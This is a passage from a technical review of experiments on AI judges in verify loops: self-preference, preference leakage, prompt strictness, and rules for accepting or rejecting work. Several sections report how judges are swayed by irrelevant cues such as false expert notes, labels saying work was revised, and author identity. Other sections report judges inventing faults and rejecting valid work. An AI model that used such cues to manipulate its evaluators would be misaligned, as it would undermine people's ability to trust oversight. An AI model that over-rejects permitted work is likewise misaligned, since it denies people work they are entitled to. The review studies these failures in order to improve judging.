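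For a verify loop, the corresponding measure would be the judge's false acceptance rate on its own invalid work minus its rate on other models' invalid work of similar difficulty. A judge that accepts 60% of its own invalid drafts and 58% of other models' has almost no self-preference, but it is still a poor judge. The critique by Roytburg and colleagues suggests that the judge often needs more skill or more evidence, and that hiding the author's identity would not be enough. It therefore gives no reason to consider self-refinement safer.

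Their baseline also leaves out the leniency that comes from a judge's own mistaken beliefs. A model that believes a wrong answer will tend to accept it from anyone, so when another model makes the same mistake, both votes go up and Δ stays near zero. When Roytburg and colleagues used only replacement answers with the same mistake as the judge's, they got similar but less precise results. The test therefore isolates a preference for the judge's own text. In self-refinement, though, the same model generates and judges the answer, so the judge always shares the generator's mistaken beliefs.

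This may also explain a disagreement about the effect of reasoning. Chen and colleagues found that judges that reasoned first were less likely to choose their own wrong answers. Roytburg and colleagues found that reasoning did not consistently reduce Δ, which rose for some Qwen judges. Reasoning can make a judge better at spotting errors without making it fairer to other authors, and a loop benefits from the better error detection whether or not fairness improves.

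### Judging fixes to one's own draft

A model biased toward its own writing could also harm a loop when it acts as the reviser, by rejecting good corrections. Guey and Bougault (2026), in *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision*, tested this with requests that included checkable requirements, such as using a particular word or avoiding commas. One model wrote a draft, and a program confirmed that the draft broke a requirement and that a small edit would fix it without breaking another. The first model then accepted or rejected the edit in the same conversation. A model from another family also accepted or rejected the edit, but in a new conversation and without knowing who had written the draft.

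Over 85 drafts, the models that wrote them rejected 15.3% of the good fixes, and the outside models rejected 20.4%. The difference is −5.1 points (95% confidence interval −12.9 to +2.7). A positive difference would have meant that models defend their own drafts. The estimate is slightly negative, but the interval includes zero, so the experiment found no clear difference.

| Model that wrote the draft | Drafts | Its own rejections | Outside model's rejections |
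|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 34 | 13.7% | 8.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 19 | 17.5% | 15.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 19 | 15.8% | 29.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 13 | 15.4% | 43.6% |

All four writer models rejected good fixes to their own drafts at about the same rate, while the rate for outside models varied fivefold. The outside model always came from a different family than the writer, so the comparison mixes the effect of authorship with differences in strictness between families. If the outside models were reluctant to accept fixes, the comparison could hide some defensiveness in the writers. Giving the same decision to a fresh copy of the writer would isolate the effect of authorship.

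Some rejections were justified. One model objected that an edit added the required name but broke a limerick's rhyme scheme, which the checking program couldn't detect. The writers cited a flaw in the edit in 38 of their 39 rejections and a preference for the original in the other.

The experiment also included no harmful edits, so we can't tell whether the models accepted fixes because they were good or because someone had proposed them. And each model received a specific correction, whereas a judge has to find the fault first. Models seem fairly willing to correct their own work once they are told what is wrong with it, which is consistent with Self-Refine's failures, where the reviser rarely misapplied good feedback. The four models tested are small or mid-sized, and none is from the current generation.

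### Preference leakage between related models

A judge can also favor work by a model trained on the judge's own output. Developers often train one model on text written by another, and Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, show that the "student" can pick up features that the other model rewards when judging. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 each answer 30,000 prompts, and trained a separate copy of a smaller model, Mistral-7B, on each set of answers. The three large models then judged the students against each other in pairs.

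For two judges A and B, each with its own student, the leakage score for A's student is

(win rate from judge A − average win rate from A and B) / (average win rate from A and B).

The overall score, which is the mean of the two students' scores, was 23.6% for GPT-4o and Gemini. If the students were equally good, the judges equally biased and ties impossible, that score would mean each judge chose its own student 61.8% of the time.

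Li and colleagues then varied how closely the judge was related to the model that had written the training data.

| Relation between the judge and the source of the training data | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Source was itself trained on the judge's output | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Same family, same series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

The judges for the last row were GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro, which are older and weaker than the others, so the low score may partly reflect poor judging. Leakage also isn't guaranteed when models judge their own students, since the score was −0.1% when GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 did so. The score measures disagreement between two judges, so it can't show which one is biased. Both of the high scores involved Gemini, whose preferences may simply differ from those of the other two.

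Judges don't seem to need to recognize their own students' answers to favor them. When asked to identify those answers, they did about as well as guessing or worse. A small text classifier could tell the three students apart 82.4% of the time, so the training had left detectable traces. In a test with a newer Gemini judge, rewriting the answers to remove stylistic habits cut the leakage score from 17.5% to 9.0% for GPT and Gemini, but only from 18.8% to 14.6% for Llama and Gemini. Leakage was lowest on questions with definite answers, such as mathematics, and higher on writing and programming.

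### What a change of judge can fix

Starting a new session with the same model probably does little to reduce self-preference. In nearly all of these experiments, the judge received the work in a new prompt, without the conversation that had produced it, so any bias they measured was present despite that separation. A new session does keep the generator's reasoning from the judge, but the same model still has the same preferences and mistaken beliefs.

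Using a judge from a different model family than the generator should remove any preference the judge has for its own text, along with the milder preference for related models. The judge may also have knowledge that the generator lacks. It can't help with problems that both models tend to get wrong, and models from different developers share many errors. A judge from a different developer also isn't guaranteed to be independent, because the generator may have been trained on the judge's output and developers seldom disclose their training data.

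Switching to a judge from another model family can also change how strict the judging is. In Guey and Bougault's experiment, the outside models' rejection rates differed by up to 35 points, far more than any authorship effect it could detect. Replacing a judge such as Claude Sonnet 4.5, which chose its own responses less often than the baseline, could even make the loop more lenient towards that model's drafts. A judge's accuracy on the task should therefore matter more than its family. In tests by Chen and colleagues, models that solved more problems were also much better at judging them, with correlations between 0.71 and 0.90.

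Hiding the author's name is easy and stops the name from influencing the judge. When Panickssery and colleagues swapped the author labels on two sets of news summaries, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 switched to preferring the summary wrongly labelled as their own in one set, but the labels made no clear difference in the other. However, the main self-preference results came from prompts with no labels, and leakage occurred even though the judges couldn't identify their students. Hiding the author more thoroughly means rewriting the work, and a paraphrased proof or program may no longer contain the fault that the judge is supposed to find.

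## Experiments that change what the judge is told

Rewriting a judge's instructions is easier than replacing the judge, and the adversarial default starts as an instruction to look for grounds to reject the work. That instruction might make the judge check more carefully, or only make it more likely to reject. In experiments from 2025 and 2026, detailed or sceptical prompts mostly just made judges more likely to reject. Judging did improve in some experiments, usually when the prompt or a test run supplied information the judge had lacked.

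### Stricter or more discerning

Suppose a judge forms an impression of each piece of work and accepts the work if that impression is favorable enough. Valid work makes a better impression on average, but some invalid work makes a better impression than some valid work. Requiring a more favorable impression therefore lowers *f* and raises *r*. More careful checking helps the judge tell valid work from invalid work, so one error rate can fall without the other rising.

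*J* can't fully separate the two effects because it also changes as the bar moves. Statisticians use another measure, *d*′, which stays the same:

*d*′ = *z*(1 − *r*) − *z*(*f*).

The function *z* converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so *z*(50%) is 0 and *z*(84%) is about 1. If the impressions of valid and invalid work each follow a bell curve of the same width, *d*′ is the distance between their averages, measured in standard deviations.

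If a judge has *d*′ = 2 and its bar is halfway between the averages, both error rates are 16% and *J* is 0.68. Raising the bar by one standard deviation lowers *f* to 2%, raises *r* to 50% and lowers *J* to 0.48, although the judge is no worse at telling good work from bad. The first section's simpler rule, that *J* stays the same when a judge only becomes stricter, therefore holds only near the halfway point.

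The extra rejections still burden a verify loop, so a fall in *J* matters even when *d*′ is steady. Small differences in *d*′ mean little because it depends on an assumption about bell curves that real judges may not satisfy.

### Longer prompts

*How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) compares 60 judge designs, which combine ten models, three prompts and two levels of reasoning effort. Gemini 3.1 Pro had answered 600 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions on many subjects. Each judge saw the question, Gemini's answer and the correct answer, and decided whether Gemini was right. The base prompt gave a minimal instruction, and the long prompt added principles, a step-by-step procedure and 14 worked examples.

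Accuracy averaged 96.5% and ranged from 92.7% to 98.3%. The paper defines leniency as the share of a judge's errors that are false acceptances, which is different from *f*. A judge whose only error in 600 verdicts is a false acceptance has a leniency of 100%. Across all 600 questions, leniency fell from 81.3% with the base prompt to 52.4% with the long one. On 124 "near-agreement" questions, where at least 90% but not all of the designs agreed, it fell from 70.2% to 12.6%.

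Leniency can fall because a judge accepts less bad work or because it rejects more good work. Multiplying each leniency figure by the number of errors distinguishes these two causes. The table shows the number of errors in 1,200 verdicts for each model and prompt.

| Judge | False acceptances, base prompt | False acceptances, long prompt | False rejections, base prompt | False rejections, long prompt |
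|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 34 | 30 | 12 | 10 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 74 | 61 | 2 | 2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 31 | 18 | 7 | 18 |
| gpt-oss 120b | 16 | 4 | 9 | 25 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 22 | 22 | 9 | 56 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 19 | 22 | 4 | 54 |
| All ten models | 330 | 249 | 76 | 226 |

With the long prompt, Gemini 3.7 Flash, the most lenient judge, made 13 fewer false acceptances and no additional false rejections. Claude Sonnet 5 improved slightly on both counts. GPT-5.5 and gpt-oss made fewer errors of one kind but more of the other. GPT-5.6 Terra rejected 47 more correct answers without catching any more wrong ones overall, and DeepSeek V4 Pro made more errors of both kinds. Those two models account for almost two thirds of the extra false rejections. Across the other eight models, the long prompt removed 84 false acceptances and added 53 false rejections.

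The short prompt, with fuller instructions and four examples, gave a better trade-off than the long one. Compared with the base prompt, it removed 47 false acceptances and added 27 false rejections. The long prompt removed only 34 more false acceptances than the short one and added 123 more false rejections.

On the 47 questions that divided the judges most, the long prompt raised accuracy from 61.8% to 66.3%, but this is weaker evidence of better judgment than it seems. With the short prompt, Gemini 3.7 Flash accepted wrong answers 64 times in two passes over these questions, so at least 32 of the 47 answers must have been wrong. When most answers are wrong, rejecting more of them raises accuracy even if the judge is no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. *J* rose by at most two points and may have fallen.

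The choice of model mattered more than the prompt. On the near-agreement questions, leniency ranged from 0% for GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Terra and gpt-oss to 100% for Gemini 3.7 Flash. But GPT-5.5's figure is based on five errors in 744 verdicts, while GPT-5.6 Terra made 57 errors, so a judge with 0% leniency can be nearly perfect or can often reject correct answers. Vaugrante and Hagendorff suggest that Gemini 3.7 Flash may also have favored answers from its own model family.

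These results are less certain for two reasons. First, when at least 90% of the judge designs agreed, the majority verdict became the label, so an error that all the judges shared counted as correct. People settled only the 47 most disputed cases. Second, the long prompt told judges to reject an answer that matched the reference if its reasoning contained a critical error, so some of the "false" rejections may be correct under that stricter rule.

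Reducing the reasoning effort changed neither accuracy nor leniency. This may not hold in verify loops, where the judge rarely has the correct answer to compare with and has to find the fault itself.

### Asking for an explanation and a fix

Judging is harder without a reference answer. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen asked five models whether a Python program met a written requirement. They used over 700 tasks from HumanEval, MBPP and QuixBugs (a set of classic algorithms with known bugs), each with one correct program and one faulty one. The direct prompt allowed only a yes or no, while the full prompt also asked for an explanation and corrected code if the answer was no.

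The table gives the error rates on HumanEval in percent, with *d*′ calculated from them.

| Judge | *f*, direct | *f*, full | *r*, direct | *r*, full | *d*′, direct | *d*′, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.4 | 0.0 | 26.2 | 73.2 | 2.6 | about 2.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.4 | 0.6 | 26.2 | 36.0 | 2.6 | 2.9 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 8.5 | 5.5 | 25.6 | 34.1 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 6.7 | 4.9 | 35.9 | 48.8 | 1.9 | 1.7 |
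| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.1 | 6.1 | 57.3 | 84.1 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

(GPT-4o accepted no faulty programs under the full prompt, which makes *d*′ infinite. The figure in the table counts half an acceptance instead of none.)

All five judges became stricter, but none clearly got better at telling correct programs from faulty ones. GPT-4o rejected 77 more correct programs and caught four more faulty ones. If half the programs reaching a loop's judge were correct, this change would improve the output after one revision only if the reviser's repair rate were more than 19 times its damage rate (using the formula in the second section).

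Two features of the experiment limit what it shows about adversarial prompts. First, GPT-4o already caught 160 of the 164 faulty programs with the direct prompt, so no instruction could have improved detection much. A test with subtler faults would leave more room for a gain. Second, the full prompt asked for the verdict before the explanation. GPT-4o does not reason privately before it answers, so it gave its verdict before writing any analysis. The extra rejections therefore probably came from the prompt implying that the answer would be no, since both follow-up steps applied only in that case. Asking the model to trace the code first and give its verdict last might produce a different result.

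Asking a judge for more than a verdict did not always make it stricter. When Jin and Chen asked Mistral for a verdict and a short explanation but no fix, its false acceptance rate on HumanEval rose from 6.7% to 14.6% and its false rejection rate fell from 35.9% to 31.1%.

A detailed prompt can do better when it tells the judge what to look for. In *Critical or Compliant?*, a list of error types helped the judge catch many more omissions without raising more false alarms, and *d*′ rose from about 0.3 to 1.6. With the prompt aimed only at omissions, *d*′ was 1.3.

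### The faults that judges invent

Jin and Chen sorted the explanations for 4,190 false rejections by the main fault each one alleged. Four kinds made up 87% of them.

| Alleged fault | Share | What the judge does |
|---|---|---|
| Logic error | 48.2% | Calls the algorithm wrong or incomplete, often with no example that could prove it |
| Added requirement | 14.1% | Rejects the code for breaking a rule that the requirement doesn't contain |
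| Boundary error | 13.2% | Reports an off-by-one mistake, such as < in place of ≤, where the code is right |
| Misread requirement | 11.7% | Mistakes one condition in the requirement for another |

The judges rarely complained about style, speed or numerical precision. They mostly alleged serious faults that did not exist, so an error validation step that filtered out minor objections would have removed few of these complaints. Jin and Chen suggest making the judge cite the clause that the code violates and give an input for which the code returns the wrong output. They did not test that prompt, but it would suit a loop well because a program can check the counterexample.

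Even a correct rejection can mislead a reviser. When GPT-4o correctly rejected a faulty program, its explanation nearly always described the symptom, such as a wrong output, but named the right type of bug in only 58% to 71% of cases, depending on the benchmark. These figures may overstate the harm, because an explanation can count as a misdiagnosis and still give a reviser enough to fix the bug. In one such case, a digit-counting loop stopped when the number reached 12 instead of 0. The judge classified the bug as missing logic, while the label was "wrong value", but the judge identified the right line and gave the correct condition.

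Jin and Chen's remedy uses the judge's own fix as evidence. When the judge rejects a program and proposes a correction, their filter runs both versions on the benchmark's tests and on extra tests that GPT-4o writes from the requirement. What follows depends on the results:

- If both versions pass and behave alike, the fix was unnecessary, and the filter changes the verdict to acceptance.
- If the original passes and the fix fails, the judge was about to break working code, and the filter again accepts the original.
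- If the original fails and the fix passes, the rejection stands.
- If both fail, the filter falls back on the benchmark's tests and lets the judge try again up to twice, with the failed tests as guidance. The rejection stands if that settles nothing.

Averaged over the five judges, the filter cut false rejections from 54.8% to 16.3% on HumanEval and from 69.0% to 28.9% on MBPP. False acceptances rose by about one percentage point on HumanEval. For Llama-3.1-8B on HumanEval, *d*′ rose from 0.7 to 2.1, so the improvement came from better discrimination rather than a return to leniency.

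But for GPT-4o, the filter did little more than undo the harm of the full prompt. Its error rates on HumanEval with the filter were 1.8% and 23.2%, close to the 2.4% and 26.2% it got by answering yes or no without running anything. The full-prompt baseline also varied between runs. Claude's false rejection rate on HumanEval was 36% in the main experiment and 46% in this one, so moderate differences between prompts may be due to chance.

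The larger reservation is that the filter had access to the tests that defined a correct program. An owner with a complete set of tests could run them instead of using the judge. The filter would be most useful to an owner with a partial set, but it would then also restore some faulty programs that the tests miss. Jin and Chen saw signs of this on QuixBugs, where the tests are often shallow and the filter raised false acceptances by 2.5 points for four of the five judges.

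### Examples of earlier verdicts

Many judge prompts include a few sample verdicts, and the mix of acceptances and rejections among them can act as an unintended default. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* tested this by having Llama-3.1-8B judge short answers to questions about videos against reference answers. The researchers changed only the four examples in the judge's prompt. On NExT-QA, one of the two question sets, human consensus accepted 113 of 200 answers. The rates below are calculated from the judge's disagreements with that consensus.

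| Acceptances among the four examples | Share the judge accepted | *f* | *r* | *d*′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 58.0% | 38% | 27% | 0.9 |
| Two (first set) | 55.5% | 46% | 37% | 0.4 |
| Two (second set) | 55.0% | 38% | 32% | 0.8 |
| Three | 86.0% | 76% | 6% | 0.8 |

When three of the four examples were acceptances, the false acceptance rate doubled and there were almost no false rejections, while *d*′ stayed within the range of the other sets. The examples therefore acted almost entirely on the judge's threshold for accepting an answer. On MSVD-QA, the second set of questions, the same examples raised the acceptance rate to 83.0%, from around the human rate of 63.5%.

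When three of the four examples were rejections, there was no comparable effect. The researchers suggest that the judge was already biased towards acceptance, so examples of acceptance strengthened that bias, while examples of rejection had to overcome it first. They did not record the judge's internal probabilities, which would have tested this.

Sample rejections may therefore be a poor way to make the judge in an adversarial loop stricter, while a prompt full of model answers marked "accept" could weaken it without anyone noticing. The evidence is thin, since it comes from one small model released in 2024, with one set of examples skewed toward acceptance and one toward rejection. The set with three acceptances also had a different mix of question types, and nobody tested a set made up only of rejections. The two balanced sets had the same mix of verdicts but gave *d*′ values of 0.4 and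 0.8, so the choice of examples matters as well as their verdicts.

### Warnings from a supposed expert

A judge in a loop often receives another opinion with the work, such as a comment from an earlier reviewer or a verdict from a cheaper model. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when that opinion is wrong. Their judges could run code, query databases and inspect the files an agent had produced. After recording each judge's normal verdict, the researchers added a note that a domain expert had already reviewed the run and reached the opposite conclusion.

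The note overturned up to 40% of a judge's correct verdicts, depending on the model and the task. All four judges (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7, Qwen3-235B and gpt-oss-120b) were affected on all five sets of tasks. One judge queried a database, confirmed that all 200 rows had migrated correctly, and then deferred to the expert and failed the run. Even a hedged remark from someone who admitted to only skimming the work reversed about one in ten correct verdicts.

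A panel of three models classified the harmful reversals by comparing each judge's work with and without the note. In 75% of Opus's reversals and 67% of Sonnet's, as in the database case, the judge investigated, reached the right conclusion and then overrode it. In these cases the judge could still tell good work from bad and the note changed only its final verdict, so more checking would not have helped. The two Claude judges reversed themselves somewhat more often in longer investigations, though harder cases may have caused both the length and the reversals.

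False reports of failure did more damage than false reports of success on four of the five sets of tasks. SWE-Bench Verified was the exception, perhaps because the agents' passing tests were hard to dismiss. So most judges were easier to mislead into rejecting good work than into approving bad work. The sample verdicts had the opposite effect on Llama.

The wording of the note mattered too. Brown and colleagues gave Sonnet a list of possible errors and counted how many more it reported when the prompt mentioned them. Stating that an error was present had a far larger effect than asking Sonnet to check for it. Notes from a domain expert had the most influence and notes from another LLM judge the least, and "definitely" had more effect than "might". All the runs in this part had failed, so some of the extra errors may have been real. Even so, the result supports adversarial instructions that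 ask the judge to look for a specific error, such as "Check whether the function changes the caller's list", over those that assert an error exists, such as "The function has a bug; find it".

The same applies to error validation. A second reviewer who sees the first one's confident verdict may defer to it, which would defeat the purpose of a second check. Giving the second reviewer only the alleged fault, framed as an open question, should reduce that risk.

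Telling the judge to distrust earlier opinions partly worked. One added line, which said that any earlier review might be unreliable and told the judge to reach its own conclusion, cut Sonnet's harmful reversals from 18% of its correct verdicts to 5%. It also cut helpful reversals from 30% of its wrong verdicts to 12%. The note always contradicted the judge, so it was true whenever the judge had been wrong. The added line removed a larger share of the harmful reversals than of the helpful ones, though Brown and colleagues emphasize the lost corrections. For a judge that is initially right 80% of the time, the note alone would lower accuracy by 8.4 points, and the note with the added line would lower it by 1.6.

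Requiring evidence reduced harmful reversals much less, from 18% to 16%, even though Sonnet had to derive the acceptance criteria itself and cite an observed artifact for each one. All these defenses had an advantage, because their authors knew what kind of note to expect.

### Telling the judge that work has been revised

From the second round on, a loop's judge may be told that it is scoring a revision. Ye, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Justice or Prejudice?*, call the effect of this information "refinement-aware bias". In their example, the original answer scores 6. The refined version scores 7 when the judge is given it alone, and the same text scores 8 when the judge is also given the original and the refining steps. To measure the bias, they had judges score answers to 500 open-ended questions with and without information about the refinement.

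Showing the original also gives the judge something worse to compare the new version with, so a higher score in that condition could come from the contrast as well as the label. In *Inside the Unfair Judge*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) test the label alone by leaving the answer unchanged and appending a sentence saying that it "has been carefully revised and professionally refined". This is one of seven kinds of irrelevant cue they test, along with the author's supposed identity and other reviewers' supposed opinions. Across all seven, negative cues lowered scores more than positive cues raised them, just as false failure reports sway judges with tools more than false success reports do.

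The same study traced these shifts inside three open-weight models, including Llama-3.1-8B. For each type of cue, the researchers found a direction in the model's internal activations along which biased inputs differed from clean ones. Pushing a clean input's activations in that direction reproduced the biased score, and pushing a biased input's activations the other way restored the original score. Random pushes of the same size had about a tenth of the effect. The answer's facts and logic never changed, so the scores moved without any new information about quality.

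If labelling a draft as revised raises its score, the label would make a judge more lenient in later rounds, when a loop is most likely to stop. It could also explain part of the growing gap between models' scores and human scores during self-refinement. The simplest precaution is to present each version as a first draft. But a judge can't confirm that the reviser fixed earlier faults unless the prompt includes them, so it's worth listing them as points to check, without saying that the reviser has addressed them.

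### Sceptical evaluators

The adversarial default can also be a role. *Trustworthy AI Through Dual-Role Reasoning* (Li-Chen, Lobo-Santos and colleagues, 2025) tested six models. Each model drafted an answer as a helpful assistant and then, in the same response, reviewed it as a critical evaluator who could change it. In one version, the evaluator was a sceptical psychologist who looked for cognitive biases and overconfidence. In a plain version, the model reflected on the draft without special instructions.

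The researchers used two multiple-choice tests, TruthfulQA and BBQ. TruthfulQA's questions are about common misconceptions. Each BBQ question is about a description of people from different social groups. "Cannot be determined" is always one of the BBQ options, and it is correct only when the description gives too little information to answer the question. The table shows the sceptical evaluator's effect on accuracy, in percentage points.

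| Model | TruthfulQA | BBQ |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | +6.1 | −6.1 |
| Llama 4 Scout | +4.5 | +0.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | +3.4 | −3.9 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | +2.0 | +0.9 |
| Gemma 3 12B | +1.9 | +0.1 |
| GPT-4o mini | +1.7 | −0.5 |

Gemma 3 27B is the extreme case. On TruthfulQA, the sceptical evaluator corrected 75 wrong answers and spoiled 25 right ones, but on BBQ it corrected 59 and spoiled 126. With plain reflection, the model changed hardly any BBQ answers and its accuracy stayed at 93%.

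In the BBQ revisions, the scepticism was a general push towards withholding judgment, which helps when the evidence is missing but hurts otherwise. Of the 185 revisions that turned a right answer wrong or a wrong one right, 180 changed the answer to "cannot be determined". In one of these, the description said that a neighbor with glasses worked as an engineer for a large tech company and that the other neighbor was unemployed. Asked who worked as a developer, the model first chose the neighbor with glasses. The evaluator then objected that engineers are not necessarily developers and withdrew the answer.

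Li-Chen and colleagues attribute the opposite results to the nature of the two tasks, but starting accuracy also had a large effect. Gemma's evaluator lowered the score on BBQ even though it repaired 54% of the wrong answers there, compared with 28% on TruthfulQA. But 90% of the BBQ drafts were already right, compared with 67% on TruthfulQA, and the evaluator damaged 13% of the right answers on BBQ and 5% on TruthfulQA. At the same repair and damage rates, it would have raised the BBQ score by about nine points if only 67% of the drafts had been right.

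One of the paper's illustrations shows that a bad correction can look convincing. Asked for the most recent US president whom *Time* had not chosen as Person of the Year, the model answered Gerald Ford. The evaluator warned of recall bias, stated that Ford had been chosen in 1974, and changed the answer to Donald Trump. The paper presents this as a successful correction, but *Time* never chose Ford, and it chose Trump in 2016.

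Critical evaluators looked best in a third test, which used 480 harmful requests. When DeepSeek-V3 worked with an ethical evaluator, its drafts complied with 73% of the requests and its final answers with 9%. With plain reflection, compliance fell only from 32% to 26%. But every request deserved a refusal, so an evaluator that refused everything would have scored perfectly.

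## Experiments that change the rule for accepting work

The owner of a verify loop can also make it stricter by changing how the loop uses the judge's verdicts, without changing the judge's instructions. The loop can reject work after a single negative verdict (an any-reject rule), or it can run a second check on each reported fault before acting on it. In most of the experiments below, such rules caught more bad work than a majority vote did. The any-reject rule also rejected more good work, and how much more depended heavily on the judge.

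### Rejecting a proof after one reported error

Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, tested three versions of the any-reject rule on mathematical proofs.

The simple version gives the judge the whole proof several times in parallel and rejects it if any check reports an error. The vertical version cuts the proof into chunks of a few lines and runs one check per chunk, asking the judge to focus on that chunk. The progressive version checks the whole proof once, then each half, then each quarter. It rejects the proof as soon as a check finds an error, so obvious mistakes take few checks to catch. With three rounds, a proof gets at most seven checks.

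In one test, GPT-5-mini judged 300 solutions to olympiad-level problems. A solution counted as valid only if human graders had given it full marks.

| Method | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs rejected | Balanced F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One check of the whole proof | 92.3% | about 67.5% | 0.780 |
| Progressive, up to seven checks | 85.7% | 84.2% | 0.849 |

Balanced F1 is the harmonic mean of the two rates before it, and the 67.5% follows from the other two figures in its row.

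Progressive checking halved the false acceptance rate, from about 32% to 16%, but nearly doubled the false rejection rate, from 7.7% to 14.3%. A higher bar alone would have produced much of this change. If *d*′ had stayed at its original 1.9, raising the bar until the false rejection rate reached 14.3% would have caught about 79% of the invalid proofs. Progressive checking caught about 84%, which suggests that the repeated, closer checks also made the judge slightly better at finding errors.

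Majority voting hardly changed Huang and colleagues' results, however many votes they added. They explain that a judge often finds a real error in only a minority of its attempts. Majority voting therefore discards most of the correct objections. In the second section's example of five independent checks that each catch 30% of bad work, it would catch only 16%, compared with 83% under the any-reject rule.

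The same researchers then used the rule in a full loop, in which Gemini 3 Pro Preview wrote, checked and revised solutions to the six problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. They graded the results by hand.

| Method | Score out of 42 | Tokens used |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt, no loop | 13 | 129,000 |
| Loop with 12 checks of the whole proof | 17 | 1,310,000 |
| Loop with progressive checks | 22 | 985,000 |

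The progressive loop gained 11 points on two problems and lost two points on a third. Each method was run only once, so some of these differences may be luck. The experiment also didn't test a loop with a single check or a majority vote, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from the any-reject rule and how much from having several attempts. On 12 harder competition problems, run three times per setting, accuracy rose as the loop went on, although the reviser sometimes made a correct solution wrong.

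### Which judges can be trusted with a veto

Huang and colleagues also read a sample of the apparent false rejections, where the judge had rejected a proof that the human graders had passed. They sorted the judge's objections into critical errors that the graders had missed, minor slips, and nonsense.

| Judge | Rejections read | Nonsense | Minor slip | Critical error the graders missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
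| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 20 | 18 | 1 | 1 |
| GPT-5-mini | 20 | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| GPT-5 | 20 | 2 | 9 | 9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 10 | 2 | 0 | 8 |

Many of the three stronger judges' "false" rejections were correct. If GPT-5-mini's 20 cases are typical, its actual false rejection rate with progressive checking is probably well below 14%. But the reviewers were assessing their own method, and they read only proofs that the judge had rejected, so they didn't look for errors in proofs that both the judge and the graders had passed.

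Nearly all of Qwen's objections were unfounded, so giving it a veto would mostly fill the loop with imaginary faults. It needs a second check on whether each fault exists. Nine of GPT-5's 20 objections were real but minor, and whether those should block a proof depends on the owner's standards, so GPT-5 mainly needs a check on whether the fault matters. An owner could find out which check a judge needs by running the judge on work known to be valid and reading its objections.

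A judge that can be trusted with a veto on one set of proofs may reject too many valid proofs on another. Nie and colleagues tested the any-reject rule, which rejects a proof if any of its 16 checks does. On Hard2Verify, a set of model-written competition proofs, GPT-5-mini rejected 82.9% of the invalid proofs and none of the valid ones under this rule. On two other sets, it rejected more than 10% of the valid proofs.

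### Proposing errors and validating them

Nie and colleagues developed OSVerify to keep the broad search for errors without letting every reported error reject a proof. It works in four steps:

1. A model splits the proof in two at a suitable point, then splits each half again. Together with the whole proof, this gives up to seven overlapping pieces.
2. For each piece, an error proposer lists possible errors. It sees the complete problem and proof, so it doesn't mistake something proved elsewhere for a gap.
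3. An error validator considers one proposed error at a time and labels it not real, minor or substantial, where "substantial" means that it invalidates the proof. The validator repeats this 16 times per error.
4. The proof's score is the largest share of "substantial" labels that any one error received. The method rejects the proof if the score reaches a threshold, which the owner sets to keep false rejections under a chosen limit.

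Step 3 is the error validation that the blog post in the first section recommended. The idea is that judging a specific alleged error is easier than searching a whole proof for one. On research-level problems, gpt-oss-120b gave invalid proofs a higher rejection score than valid ones in 68% of random pairs. When the same model judged proposed errors, it scored a substantial error above an insubstantial one in 90% of pairs. The second test doesn't require the model to find the error, though, and GPT-6 Astra supplied its labels.

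The next table shows the percentage of invalid proofs rejected when at most 5% of valid proofs are rejected. "Voting" means the judge checks the whole proof 16 times and rejects it if it fails enough of those checks. FirstProof-Eval contains the research-level problems.

| Judge | Test set | Voting | OSVerify | OSVerify, trained validator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | Putnam100 | 38.4 | 70.4 | 89.6 |
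| gpt-oss-120b | Hard2Verify | 69.2 | 84.7 | 83.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | FirstProof-Eval | 35.9 | 58.0 | 62.3 |
| GPT-5-mini | Putnam100 | 58.1 | 82.9 | – |
| GPT-5-mini | Hard2Verify | 82.9 | 85.7 | – |
| GPT-5-mini | FirstProof-Eval | 42.6 | 60.0 | – |

Suppose one candidate proof in 20 is valid and a human expert reads every proof that passes. Under the formula in the second section, with the Putnam100 rates for gpt-oss-120b, the expert would read 13.3 proofs for each valid one kept with voting, 6.9 with OSVerify and 3.1 with the trained validator.

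More computing doesn't fully explain the improvement. When both methods used about 128,000 tokens per proof on Putnam100, voting caught 41% of the invalid proofs and OSVerify caught 86%. On Hard2Verify, adding the validator to two other error-finding methods raised the catch rate of a debate between models from 78.8% to 84.6%, and that of a method that checks proofs block by block from 89.6% to 94.4%.

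These test sets are small. Putnam100 has 50 valid proofs and the other two have 37 and 35, so a 5% limit allows two false rejections on the first and one on each of the others. Nie and colleagues also used the test proofs themselves to choose the thresholds for the main results, which an owner can't do with new work. In a fairer test, they set the threshold using 100 valid solutions to other Putnam problems. OSVerify then rejected 45 of the 58 invalid proofs in Putnam100 and two of the 50 valid ones. Voting could meet the same limit only by accepting every proof.

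The validator's large gain on Putnam100 after training may partly reflect writing style. The valid proofs in that set are official solutions, and language models wrote the invalid ones. If the Putnam training examples are split the same way, the validator could have learned to trust official-looking prose. Training added only 4.3 points on FirstProof-Eval and slightly lowered the result on Hard2Verify, where models wrote both the valid and the invalid proofs.

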